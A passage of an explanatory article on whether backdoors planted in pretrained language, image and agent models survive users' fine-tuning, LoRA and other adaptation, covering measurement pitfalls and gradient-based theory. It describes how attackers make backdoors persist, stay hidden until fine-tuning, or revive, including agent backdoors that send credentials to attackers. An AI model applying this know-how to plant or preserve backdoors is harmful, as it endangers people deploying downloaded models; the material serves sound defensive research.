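# How the Way a Pretrained Model Is Adapted Determines Whether Its Hidden Backdoors Survive

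## What is an inherited backdoor, and how do users adapt the models that carry one?

An inherited backdoor is a hidden behaviour already in a machine-learning model's weights when a user obtains the model. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The behaviour appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so a user who checks its accuracy on ordinary test data will usually find nothing wrong.

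Most users can't afford pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large general dataset. The risk arises because they instead download a model that someone else has pretrained and train it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. This further training is called adaptation. The released model is the pretrained model as the user receives it, before any adaptation.

Adapting pretrained models is very common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, and traces large family trees that link fine-tuned models to their parents. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if it reuses the other's weights and changes them through more training, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) or merging with other models. Reusing the architecture or the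 code is not enough. The same test works for inherited backdoors, since they are passed on through the weights.

Companies also build products this way. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started its Composer 2 model from the weights of Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, then added continued pretraining, a short supervised stage and large-scale reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, cite Composer 2 as an ordinary example of a developer controlling the later training but starting from someone else's weights, not as a suspected attack.

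Checks on a downloaded model file cannot rule out a backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained models, and found one well-used entry whose published checksum did not match the download and 22 entries with no checksum. Even a matching checksum only confirms that the file is the one its publisher listed. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that the safer SafeTensors format guards against malicious code hidden in a model file but not against malicious behaviour in the weights.

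### Trigger, target behaviour and the two basic measures

A backdoor links a trigger to a target behaviour, the output the attacker wants. In the best-known image example, Gu and colleagues trained a detector of US traffic signs to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign (the target behaviour) whenever it had a small sticker on it (the trigger). When they stuck a note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

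Two numbers describe such a model:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. With three different stickers, the detector mislabelled between 90% and 94% of stop signs as intended.
- Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It averaged between 87% and 90% for the three backdoored detectors, against 90% for an honestly trained one.

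An attacker wants both the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy to be high, because a low ASR makes the backdoor useless and low clean accuracy leads the user to reject the model.

The same thing works in text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier was 0.11% confident that one scathing review was positive. When the attackers added a single rare, meaningless word, its confidence rose to 100%. A rare word suits the attacker because a common one would set off the backdoor by accident, and ordinary fine-tuning data would probably overwrite the common word's effect.

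For models that act as agents, the target behaviour is an action, such as running a command that sends private credentials to the attacker, and the share of tasks the agent completes replaces clean accuracy. Some papers report a flip rate, which excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Careful papers also adapt a clean model as a control.

### What the attacker controls, and what the user controls

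The attacker controls the model only until its release. Kurita and colleagues define the attacker's problem as finding poisoned weights θ_P that make L_P(FT(θ_P)) small. FT is whatever fine-tuning the user carries out, and L_P is a loss, a number that falls as the model gives the target behaviour on triggered inputs more reliably. Fine-tuning makes the problem difficult because the attacker must choose θ_P beforehand, without knowing the user's learning rate or optimizer. The fine-tuned model must also still do the user's task well.

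The attacker's knowledge of the user's data varies between studies, which matters when comparing their results. Kurita and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. One has the full fine-tuning dataset, which is realistic if the user trains on a public benchmark. The other has only surrogate data, a dataset for a similar task from another domain. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, assume the attacker has surrogate data with a similar distribution of labels. In Zhan and colleagues' agent experiments, the attacker knows the task domain and the software around the model but has none of the developer's training data.

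Other attackers design a backdoor to work across tasks. *Patronus* (2025) describes an adversary who uploads a compromised language model to a public site and wants the trigger to work on whatever task the victim later chooses. *BadEncoder* (2021) plants a backdoor in an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (a representation). Users build their own classifiers on these representations, and classifiers for several different tasks inherit the backdoor.

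The user, for their part, has clean data, can change any weight, and does not know that a trigger exists.

### Inherited backdoors and backdoors planted downstream

An attacker can also reach the finished model through the data that the user trains on. For AI agents, *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poisoning this data from poisoning the base model. An attacker who poses as a data provider can slip poisoned examples into the developer's fine-tuning set. An attacker who controls some web pages can hide instructions there, which a "teacher" agent follows while collecting training examples, so that the examples it records are poisoned. An attacker who poses as a model provider can release a base model that already contains the backdoor, which the developer then fine-tunes on clean data. Only the poisoned base model gives an inherited backdoor. *Backdoor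 Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) draws the same distinction for language models.

People often confuse results from training on poisoned downstream data with results from training on clean data, and the mistake can reverse a conclusion. Poisoned examples reinforce the link between trigger and target. Clean data contain no examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour, so whether the backdoor survives depends on how much the training disturbs the existing link. More epochs therefore tend to strengthen the backdoor when the data are poisoned and weaken it when they are clean.

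The vocabulary adds to the confusion, because a paper on "backdoors and LoRA" may study either how well a small update learns a trigger or how well a small update on clean data forgets one. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by whether they use full-parameter fine-tuning, parameter-efficient fine-tuning or no fine-tuning. In its formal definitions, the fine-tuning runs on poisoned data and so installs the backdoor.

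Users can also fine-tune a model as a deliberate defence. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) includes a "standalone" scenario in which the user could deploy the downloaded classifier as it is, but fine-tunes it solely to remove any backdoor, using a clean version of its original training data. The backdoor is still inherited, but the user has no new task, so fine-tuning may change the weights less.

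### What each adaptation regime trains

An adaptation regime is the set of choices a user makes in further training: which weights change, how fast, for how long and on what data. In a gradient step, the training program calculates how the loss on a batch of examples depends on each trainable weight, then moves those weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η in the update w ← w − η∇L(w), controls how far the weights move in each step. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

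In full fine-tuning, the user starts from the released weights, usually replaces the last layer with one that fits the new labels, and trains all the weights together.

In partial freezing, the user keeps the released weights in some layers and trains the rest, usually the later ones, because early layers tend to extract general features. Gu and colleagues imitated a user who takes a network for US traffic signs, freezes its convolutional layers (which pick out visual features), and retrains the three layers above them from scratch on Swedish signs. Users can tune how many layers to train. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, tried a range of depths on 17 text-classification tasks, and the best choice trained a little over half of the network on average.

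In linear probing, the extreme case, the user freezes the whole encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs. If the encoder gives 512 numbers per image and the task has ten classes, the classifier has 512 × 10 weights plus 10 offsets, or 5,130 parameters. Users sometimes combine regimes. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) recommends linear probing before full fine-tuning, for accuracy reasons unrelated to backdoors.

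The next four regimes are forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), in which the user trains a small set of added or selected parameters and leaves most of the pretrained weights fixed. Researchers developed these methods mainly for transformers, the layered networks behind most current language models.

Adapters are small new modules placed between the existing parts of the network. In the design of Houlsby and colleagues, each module reduces a vector of d numbers to m numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original vector. Each module has 2md + d + m parameters, or 17,008 for d = 1,000 and m = 8. The user trains the adapters, the final classifier and the layer-normalization parameters, which rescale the numbers passing between layers. At first, the modules barely change their input, so the network behaves almost exactly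 as released.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, adds no new layers. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix. The user picks the rank r, which is small, and the constant α scales the correction. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 W has 1,000,000 weights. At rank 8, B and A have 8,000 entries each, so the user trains 16,000 parameters, or 1.6% as many. At this rank, however, the product BA can act along at most 8 independent directions, while an unrestricted update could use all 1,000.

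B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the released model, with any backdoor intact. After training, the user can add (α/r)BA into W and store the sum as an ordinary matrix. Every entry of that matrix may then differ from its released value, even though training adjusted only 16,000 numbers. Users also choose which matrices to correct. Hu and colleagues mostly applied LoRA to two of the four matrices in each attention block, the part of a transformer layer where each position in the text draws information from others.

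Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user places a few extra vectors in front of the embedded input and trains only those. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) count 20,480 trainable parameters for a five-vector prompt on a T5 model with 11 billion parameters.

Prefix tuning extends the idea to every layer. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) train vectors that the frozen model attends to at each layer as if they were the activations of extra text before the input. In their main experiments, these vectors amount to about 0.1% of the model's parameter count.

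Hu and colleagues ran most of these regimes on the same two language models, so the regimes' sizes can be compared. Where they tried more than one size of a regime, the table gives the smallest and the largest.

| Regime | Trainable parameters, GPT-2 Medium | Trainable parameters, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 355 million | 175 billion |
| Last two layers only | 25 million | not tested |
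| Adapters | 0.37 to 11 million | 7.1 to 40 million |
| LoRA | 0.35 million | 4.7 to 38 million |
| Prefix tuning (vectors at every layer) | 0.35 million | 20 million |
| Trained input vectors only | not tested | 3.2 million |

These parameter counts don't reliably predict what happens to a backdoor. LoRA and prefix tuning train the same number of parameters on GPT-2 Medium, but LoRA changes the function the weights compute, while prefix tuning changes only the inputs to that function.

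Developers usually train agents with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. This sequence differs from the regimes above in its training signal. In the supervised stage, the developer trains the model to reproduce good examples token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the reinforcement stage, the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For their software-engineering agents, Zhan and colleagues score an attempt 1 if it fixes the bug, give partial credit if the attempted fix resembles the correct one, and score it 0 if there is no fix. A developer can run either stage on all the weights or through LoRA, so "reinforcement learning" alone does not specify a regime.

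### The same backdoor under two regimes

Sha and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of an image encoder with a BadEncoder backdoor on a clean dataset. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.8% to 12.7% after one epoch, which took about fifteen seconds of GPU time. Attacks of this type normally assume that the user freezes the encoder and trains only a classifier on top, and Sha and colleagues note that most of them keep a high ASR in that case. The same downloaded encoder can therefore have a backdoor that stays near 100% ASR for one user and largely disappears for another, even though neither was looking for it.

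## How is survival measured, and when do the numbers mislead?

Survival is the effect a backdoor still has after adaptation, compared with a clean model adapted the same way. Most papers report only the backdoored model's attack success rate (ASR), without the clean model's rate for comparison. ASR alone can mislead because it can be high in a model with no working backdoor and low in a model whose backdoor later returns.

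### Three rates

Let f be the adapted model, t the target label, x a test input with true label y, and x′ the same input with the trigger added. Three rates are in use:

- ASR = the share of all inputs for which f(x′) = t
- Flip rate = #{y ≠ t, f(x) ≠ t and f(x′) = t} / #{y ≠ t}, where # means "the number of inputs with"
- False triggering rate = the share of all inputs for which f(x) = t

The attack success rate (ASR) includes inputs that would have received the target label anyway, while the flip rate counts only those whose label the trigger changed. The false triggering rate is measured on inputs without the trigger. It suits target behaviours that a normal model would never show, such as running a malicious command. For a classifier, it would count correct predictions of the target label as false alarms.

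Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, report both ASR and flip rate, which can differ greatly. In one test, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 image encoders to classify tissue images from the Camelyon17 dataset as "tumour" or "no tumour", with "no tumour" as the attack's target label. They used clean images from three hospitals for fine-tuning and images from a fourth for testing. Latent, an older attack designed for users who freeze part of the encoder, had an ASR of 57.0% but a flip rate of only 1.9%. Nearly all its apparent successes were images that the model would have labelled "no tumour" without the trigger.

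A two-class task produces such numbers even when the trigger does nothing. Suppose half of 100 test images show no tumour and the model is right 83% of the time on each class, about its average accuracy here. It will label about 50 images "no tumour", roughly 42 correctly and 8 wrongly, so the ASR is 50%.

The problem shrinks with more classes. On UC Merced, a 21-class dataset of aerial scenes, the same attack had an ASR of 5.4% and a flip rate of 0.1%. In a test on handwritten digits with "2" as the target, Jin and colleagues measured an ASR of 10.37% for their own attack, but the models also labelled 10.32% of the images "2" without the trigger, so the backdoor had no measurable effect.

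The flip rate has a weakness too. A two-class task has only one wrong answer, so any trigger that damages a tumour image enough to cause an error also causes a flip. A tester needs a clean model to find out how often this happens.

### The missing clean control

The control is a clean model adapted in the same way. Its ASR on the same triggered inputs shows how often the target behaviour appears for reasons other than the backdoor. Subtracting that rate from the backdoored model's ASR gives the backdoor's effect.

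Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this control in full in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of language models to plant a backdoor, then trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. They tested poisoned and clean models, with and without the trigger. The clean models never produced the malicious command, even on triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of outputs. Almost every success with the trigger therefore came from the backdoor.

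Tests without the trigger also matter, because a high ASR doesn't show that the trigger has any effect if the model also misbehaves on most clean inputs. Zhan and colleagues built two variants of a software-engineering agent that issued the malicious command on 99% and 87% of clean inputs before any further training.

Two studies often cited on LoRA lack this control. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA and several kinds of prompt tuning on text classifiers. Its tables give clean accuracy but no ASR for models without a backdoor. Luong and Chen report no ASR for a clean model either. The two studies are also not independent, since Luong and Chen took their main figures for full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA from the earlier paper.

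The omission matters most for CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. Two of the three triggers that Zhao and colleagues tested insert either a meaningless token or a fixed, unrelated sentence into the text. Either insertion can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable. The target label is 0, which means "unacceptable" in the public dataset, so a model that gives a triggered sentence this label may be classifying it correctly.

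Neither paper raises this possibility, so it is an inference, but some of the results fit it. On CoLA, both inserted triggers kept an ASR above 95% under every regime, including full fine-tuning. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, full fine-tuning of the language model RoBERTa cut the ASR of the same two triggers to 14% and 9%. The third trigger rewrites the sentence in a particular grammatical structure without inserting anything. On CoLA, its ASR was only 16% to 50% with BERT, though it was 61% to 99% with LLaMA, a larger model.

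Other results count against the inference. Luong and Chen designed a modified LoRA to remove backdoors, and it cut the ASR of the meaningless token on CoLA to about 5% for BERT and 6% for RoBERTa, with clean accuracy still at 82% to 83%. So a competent CoLA classifier need not reject a sentence because of one stray token. For the inserted sentence, the ASR after the same method was still 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa. The figures near 100% probably reflect both a real backdoor and some correct answers, but nobody can tell the proportions without a clean model's ASR.

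A clean control is also important when the attacker optimises the trigger. Jin and colleagues first chose a trigger that pushes models fine-tuned on clean data towards the target class, then planted the backdoor. Carefully chosen noise can fool an ordinary image classifier, so this trigger might partly work on a model that never had a backdoor. The flip rate cannot separate the trigger's own effect from the backdoor's, and their main comparison of attacks includes no clean model.

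### How testing choices change the result

A language model can give different outputs to the same prompt, so the ASR depends on how many outputs the tester draws. Hu and colleagues found the malicious command in 50.9% of individual outputs from their models with 4 billion parameters. When they drew 32 outputs per prompt and counted a success if any contained the command, the rate was 92.7%. They prefer the second measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This measure is reasonable for judging risk, but it isn't comparable with a rate based on one output per prompt.

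Comparing the two measures also shows how evenly the backdoor works across prompts. In the same study, the command appeared in 1.8% of outputs with a rarer trigger. If every output had the same 1.8% chance, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 outputs would be 1 − (1 − 0.018)³², or about 44%. The actual share was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts.

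Zhan and colleagues instead drew one output for each of 100 triggered prompts, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. This makes results repeatable, but it can miss a malicious action that is fairly likely but never the most likely. The sample is also small. An ASR of 20% on 100 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%, and a change from 7% to 8% comes from a single prompt. Zero false alarms in 100 clean inputs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

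The trigger's position can change the measured ASR by more than sampling error does. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter agent had an ASR of 20% when the trigger was at a random point in the interaction and 2% when it was at the first possible point. The choice of data also affects the ASR. In earlier experiments, where the attacker's, developer's and test data partly overlapped, the corresponding agent kept an ASR of 40% with the trigger at random points. For a 3-billion-parameter agent, the ASR was 49% with the overlapping data and 8% with separate tasks. The datasets also differed in other ways, so overlap may not explain the whole gap.

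#### Testing too early

A test of the released model can miss a backdoor that starts working only after further training. In the pretraining experiments of Hu and colleagues, models with 1.7 billion parameters had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.9% after pretraining and 55.9% after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests in a chat format. The test prompts used that format, which the pretrained models had not yet learned. Once the models learned it from the clean instruction data, the backdoor began to work in it.

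An attacker can also hide a backdoor deliberately. One encoder that Jin and colleagues prepared had an ASR of 0.01% before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. Before fine-tuning, it also classified only 2% of the clean images correctly, about what guessing among the 45 classes would achieve. Testing a model on a task it cannot yet do is a poor way to predict how it will behave after fine-tuning.

#### Relying on one training run

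Random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, can change the result greatly. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Hu and colleagues trained most of their poisoned models with three seeds. After all the clean training, the 1.7-billion-parameter models averaged an ASR of 51.9%, but individual runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. A researcher who did only one run could have concluded that the backdoor mostly disappears or that it mostly survives, depending on the seed.

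For cost reasons, they used a single seed to test smaller amounts of poisoned data. The final ASR was 0.8% when poison made up 0.01% of the data, and 1.4% with one-twentieth as much poison. They attribute the higher ASR with less poison to noise. Jin and colleagues likewise have only one LoRA run, with an ASR of 55%. This shows that their backdoor can survive LoRA, but not how often it does.

### Comparing one regime with another

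A researcher can claim that one adaptation regime keeps backdoors and another removes them only if the other training choices are fair to both. The learning rate is the hardest choice to make fair, because regimes need different rates. Zhao and colleagues used rates that differed by up to a factor of 100 between tuning methods, and found that, of the settings they varied, only the learning rate noticeably affected the ASR. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of which parameters the user trains with the effect of how far each step moves them. Using the same rate everywhere would not fix this, since a rate that suits full fine-tuning may barely train a prompt. It would be fairer to test several rates for each regime and report the ASR at each one.

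Clean accuracy should also be similar across the adaptation methods being compared. On CoLA, the backdoored RoBERTa model reached 86% clean accuracy with full fine-tuning but only 72% with prompt tuning. A model that has learned less of the new task may keep its backdoor because training had less effect overall. Low accuracy can also make a backdoor seem to have been removed, if the model is damaged and fails at the attacker's task along with the user's.

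Accuracy after adaptation can also hide an earlier loss. When Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor in their 30-billion-parameter agent, it went from solving 101 of 300 benchmark tasks to solving 20. Comparing two backdoored versions would not reveal that drop.

Luong and Chen combine the two measures by subtracting the ASR from clean accuracy. This makes methods easy to rank, but very different models can get nearly the same score. On CoLA with BERT, a defence that filters suspicious words scores 26 (64% accuracy, 38% ASR), while a variant of LoRA scores 25 (82% accuracy, 57% ASR). Luong and Chen also report the best of several runs for the methods they ran themselves, which makes those methods look better than they would in a typical run.

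### Does a low ASR mean that the backdoor is gone?

A low ASR shows that the trigger rarely works at the time of the test. The weights may still contain most of what the backdoor needs. Jin and colleagues tested this with fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons which stay inactive on clean inputs. They applied it to a fine-tuned ResNet-50 that had 93% clean accuracy and an 87% ASR:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | ASR |
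|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| After pruning | 61.7% | 20.1% |
| After more training on clean data | 92.4% | 47.6% |

Pruning seemed to remove most of the backdoor, but it also ruined the classifier. Any user would then retrain the model to recover its accuracy, and retraining on trigger-free data brought back much of the backdoor. A second defence, MIMIC, which uses a reference encoder to guide the repair, cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 4% in all four versions of the test, but after more clean training the average ASR rose to between 7% and 47%. The rebound was smaller when the reference encoder was clean than when it was a pruned copy of the suspect model.

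These rebounds have two possible explanations. The link between trigger and target may have stayed in the weights, too weak to affect the output until training restored the features around it. Or the optimised trigger may work on many models that have learned this task, in which case it would start working again as soon as the classifier did. Testing the trigger on a clean model trained on the same task would help distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the attack was designed to become active during fine-tuning, so ordinary backdoors may rebound less.

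More clean training can also weaken a backdoor that remains. Zhan and colleagues continued training an agent that still had a 17% attack success rate (ASR). New data lowered the ASR to 2%, while more of the old data left it at 16%. An attacker may also try to revive a backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024), which Jin and colleagues cite, is about this kind of attack.

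### A checklist for a survival test

- Adapt a clean copy of the model in the same way, and test it on the same triggered inputs.
- Report the flip rate for classifiers, or the false triggering rate for agents, alongside the ASR.
- Check that adding the trigger does not change the correct answer.
- Keep the attacker's data, the user's data and the test data separate.
- Test after every training stage, in the format that the finished model will use.
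- Tune the learning rate for each regime, and compare regimes at similar clean accuracy.
- Use several seeds and give the full range of results.
- State how many prompts and outputs the test used, and where the trigger appeared.
- If the ASR falls, train the model further on clean data and test it again before calling the backdoor removed.

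## Why does training on clean data erase a backdoor at all?

Clean data contain no trigger, so no example pairs the trigger with the correct output. Training on them can still weaken a backdoor, because triggered and clean inputs share features and therefore weights. A classifier with two weights is enough to show how this works.

### A classifier with two weights

Each input has two numbers. The first represents an ordinary feature of the task and the second represents the trigger. The classifier multiplies them by its weights, 2 and −6, and adds the results to get the margin. It picks the positive class if the margin is above zero.

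A clean positive example, (1, 0), has a margin of 2, so the classifier labels it correctly. Adding the trigger changes the input to (1, 1) and the margin to 2 − 6 = −4, so the classifier picks the negative class, which is the attacker's target.

Suppose a user trains this classifier on the clean example. Each gradient step adds a small multiple of the input to the weights. The second number in the input is 0, so the trigger weight stays at −6 however long the training lasts. The first weight grows, which also raises the triggered margin because the triggered input contains the ordinary feature. Once the first weight has risen by more than 4, the triggered margin is above zero and the attack fails. The trigger is outweighed but not removed, so the attack would work again if later training brought the first weight back below 6.

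The result changes if clean inputs slightly activate the trigger feature, as (1, 0.2) does. Adding s times this input to the weights gives 2 + s and −6 + 0.2s, so the triggered margin becomes −4 + 1.2s. The attack now fails when s reaches about 3.3, and by then the trigger weight has also moved from −6 to about −5.3.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the user needs about 4,000 steps with (1, 0) but only about 700 with (1, 0.2), a much larger difference than that between 4 and 3.3. A backdoor that interferes with clean inputs leaves errors for clean training to correct, and here the trigger weight has lowered the clean margin from 2 to 0.8. The lower margin accounts for most of the difference in training time, because with the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the steps get smaller as the clean margin grows.

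Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would reduce the trigger weight even with (1, 0), but slowly. With a decay coefficient of 0.0005 and the same learning rate, halving the trigger weight would take about 14,000 steps.

### Why overlap is common in deep networks

In a deep network, most weights act on the outputs of hidden units rather than on the raw input. Clean photographs may never contain the attacker's sticker, but they will contain edges, colours and textures that activate some of the same units as the sticker.

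This overlap has its effect through the gradient. If a layer computes h = Wz from the activations z, the gradient for W is δzᵀ, where δ is the error signal from later layers. For a clean and a triggered example, the inner product of their gradients (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is (z · z′)(δ · δ′), where primes mark the triggered example. Training on the clean example therefore affects the triggered output through this layer only to the extent that the two inputs activate the same units.

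The second factor, δ · δ′, determines the direction of the effect. In a two-class network whose activations are never negative, a clean example from the non-target class weakens the backdoor through the final layer, while a clean example from the target class strengthens it. Overlap therefore doesn't always erode the backdoor. If the network represents triggered inputs much like ordinary members of the target class, clean examples of that class help preserve it.

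Text models can come closer to the (1, 0) case. Kurita and colleagues expected a rare trigger word's embedding (the vector that represents the word inside the model) to have a gradient near zero during fine-tuning, because the word hardly ever appears in the data. The layers that process the embedding still receive gradients, since they process every other word as well.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) gives some direct evidence that backdoors and ordinary abilities share parts of a language model. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, it compares the attention heads (the units inside an attention block) that respond to language-related triggers with those used for the corresponding natural languages. The overlap, as a fraction of all heads in either set, was between 0.18 and 0.43, against nearly zero for shuffled sets. For two sets of ten heads, that would mean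 three to six in common. Triggers tied to a language are especially likely to share language heads, so other backdoors may overlap less.

### What one training step does to a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues express the effect of clean training in a single formula. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss (L_P in the attacker's problem) and L_cl the loss on the user's clean data. G_bd and G_cl are the gradients of these losses at the released weights θ. One clean step with learning rate η moves the weights to θ′ = θ − ηG_cl. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the change in the weights. This gives

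L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η G_bd · G_cl

If the inner product of the clean-loss and backdoor-loss gradients is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the clean step strengthens the backdoor, even though the data contain no trigger. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the backdoor loss.

In the toy classifier, the inner product is about −0.002 when the clean input is (1, 0) and −0.007 when it is (1, 0.2). Both are negative because the triggered input always contains the ordinary feature.

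Because the inner product is the same in either order, clean training hardly disturbs a backdoor that hardly disturbs the clean task, at least to first order. This makes defense harder, because attackers already want such backdoors to keep clean accuracy high. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that earlier work had identified orthogonal gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. But *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the backdoor and clean tasks are not always strictly orthogonal, and that they overlap considerably for some attacks.

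Kurita and colleagues derived the same first-order expression in 2020 and tested it as an attacker would, by preparing a text classifier so that the inner product would not be negative. They used IMDb film reviews as surrogate data, and the user then fine-tuned all the weights on SST-2 reviews. The resulting model labelled 99.8% of triggered negative reviews as positive, compared with 14.5% without the adjustment and 4.2% for a clean model.

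This supports the formula, but only in one setting. The unadjusted model also had much lower clean accuracy (83.1% against 92.7%), so it may have been damaged in other ways. With surrogate reviews from Yelp or Amazon, both versions reached 100%.

### Backdoor strength and gradient compatibility

The formula contains a starting loss and a change, and Zhan and colleagues turn these into two measurable properties of a released model:

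- Backdoor strength is S = −log(L_bd + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A lower backdoor loss means greater strength.
- Gradient compatibility is C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖, where ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. It measures how much of the clean gradient lies along the backdoor gradient, and it has the same sign as the inner product.

Models with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% can still differ in strength, because each extra point of strength divides the loss by about 2.7 even when the ASR can't rise any further. The 7-billion-parameter agent, for example, had a strength of 10.9 on release, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002.

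In the toy classifier, this hidden reserve makes the backdoor much slower to erase. The attack succeeds on the triggered input whether the trigger weight is −6 or −10, but clean training on (1, 0) needs about 220,000 steps to defeat it at −10, compared with 4,000 at −6. The first weight has to move further, and each step moves it less than the one before.

Ordinary backdoors, which the attacker has not prepared to survive training, had negative compatibility in all three of the agents that Zhan and colleagues tested. (They measured compatibility on the attacker's clean data, not the developer's.)

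| Model size | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

The agent with the strongest and least incompatible backdoor kept the highest ASR, which is consistent with the formula, but three models of different sizes are weak evidence.

#### The diagnostic sweeps

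For a better test, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model by adding two LoRA corrections to it in different proportions. They had trained one correction mainly for strength and the other mainly for compatibility. They then gave every variant the same clean supervised training, with at least two runs each.

Among variants with compatibility close to zero (between −0.009 and 0.008), the ASR after training rose with strength, from 23% for the weakest variants to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among variants of nearly equal strength (12.8 to 13.0 in one group, 14.5 to 14.8 in another), the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. Random corrections of the same size barely changed compatibility, so accidental changes to the weights may rarely produce a highly compatible backdoor.

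The sweeps have several limits:

- Strength and compatibility depend on the same weights, so the comparisons separate them only approximately.
- The experiments used the earlier, partly overlapping data.
- The strength sweep covered compatibility values near zero, while the ordinary backdoors in the table are all clearly below that. A plain backdoor of the same strength might survive less well.
- All the variants share one kind of agent and one malicious command.

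The two variants that issued the malicious command on most clean inputs suggest that a third property matters. Clean training brought both to an ASR of 0% within the first epoch, while the ordinary 7-billion-parameter backdoor, with a strength of 10.9 and a compatibility of −0.079, kept 20%. One variant had a compatibility closer to zero than that backdoor (−0.058). The other was stronger (11.7) but had a compatibility of −0.508.

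A likely reason for the rapid loss is that these models misbehaved on inputs that the clean data cover, so each example corrected the behaviour directly. Zhan and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate this effect, but this explanation fits the toy classifier, where a backdoor that affects clean inputs disappears sooner.

#### Beyond the first step

The formula describes one small step, but Zhan and colleagues' supervised training took 3,000 steps. The gradients change during training, so a backdoor that is compatible at the start may not stay compatible.

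Large steps cause a further problem. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, study an attack on CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions. They bound the change in the backdoor loss after one clean step:

ΔL_bd ≤ −η G_bd · G_cl + ½κη²‖G_cl‖²

Here κ is the largest curvature of the backdoor loss along the step, or the fastest rate at which its slope changes. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate η. Even when the inner product is positive, the bound rules out a rise in the backdoor loss only if η is at most 2(G_bd · G_cl) / (κ‖G_cl‖²). A larger step may overshoot and damage a backdoor that smaller steps would have preserved, which is one reason to expect the learning rate to affect whether a backdoor survives.

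Liang and colleagues also prove that the two gradients do not oppose each other when, roughly, the average representation of triggered images is much closer to that of the target class than the target class is to other classes. The encoder then represents a triggered image almost as a normal member of the target class, so training that keeps the class's representations together also keeps the backdoor.

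*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that, for language models, if the gradients align and fine-tuning lowers the clean loss, the upper limit on the backdoor loss also falls. Such results hold near the released weights. The attacker chooses those weights but cannot stop the user from training the model far away from them.

### Does enough clean training always work?

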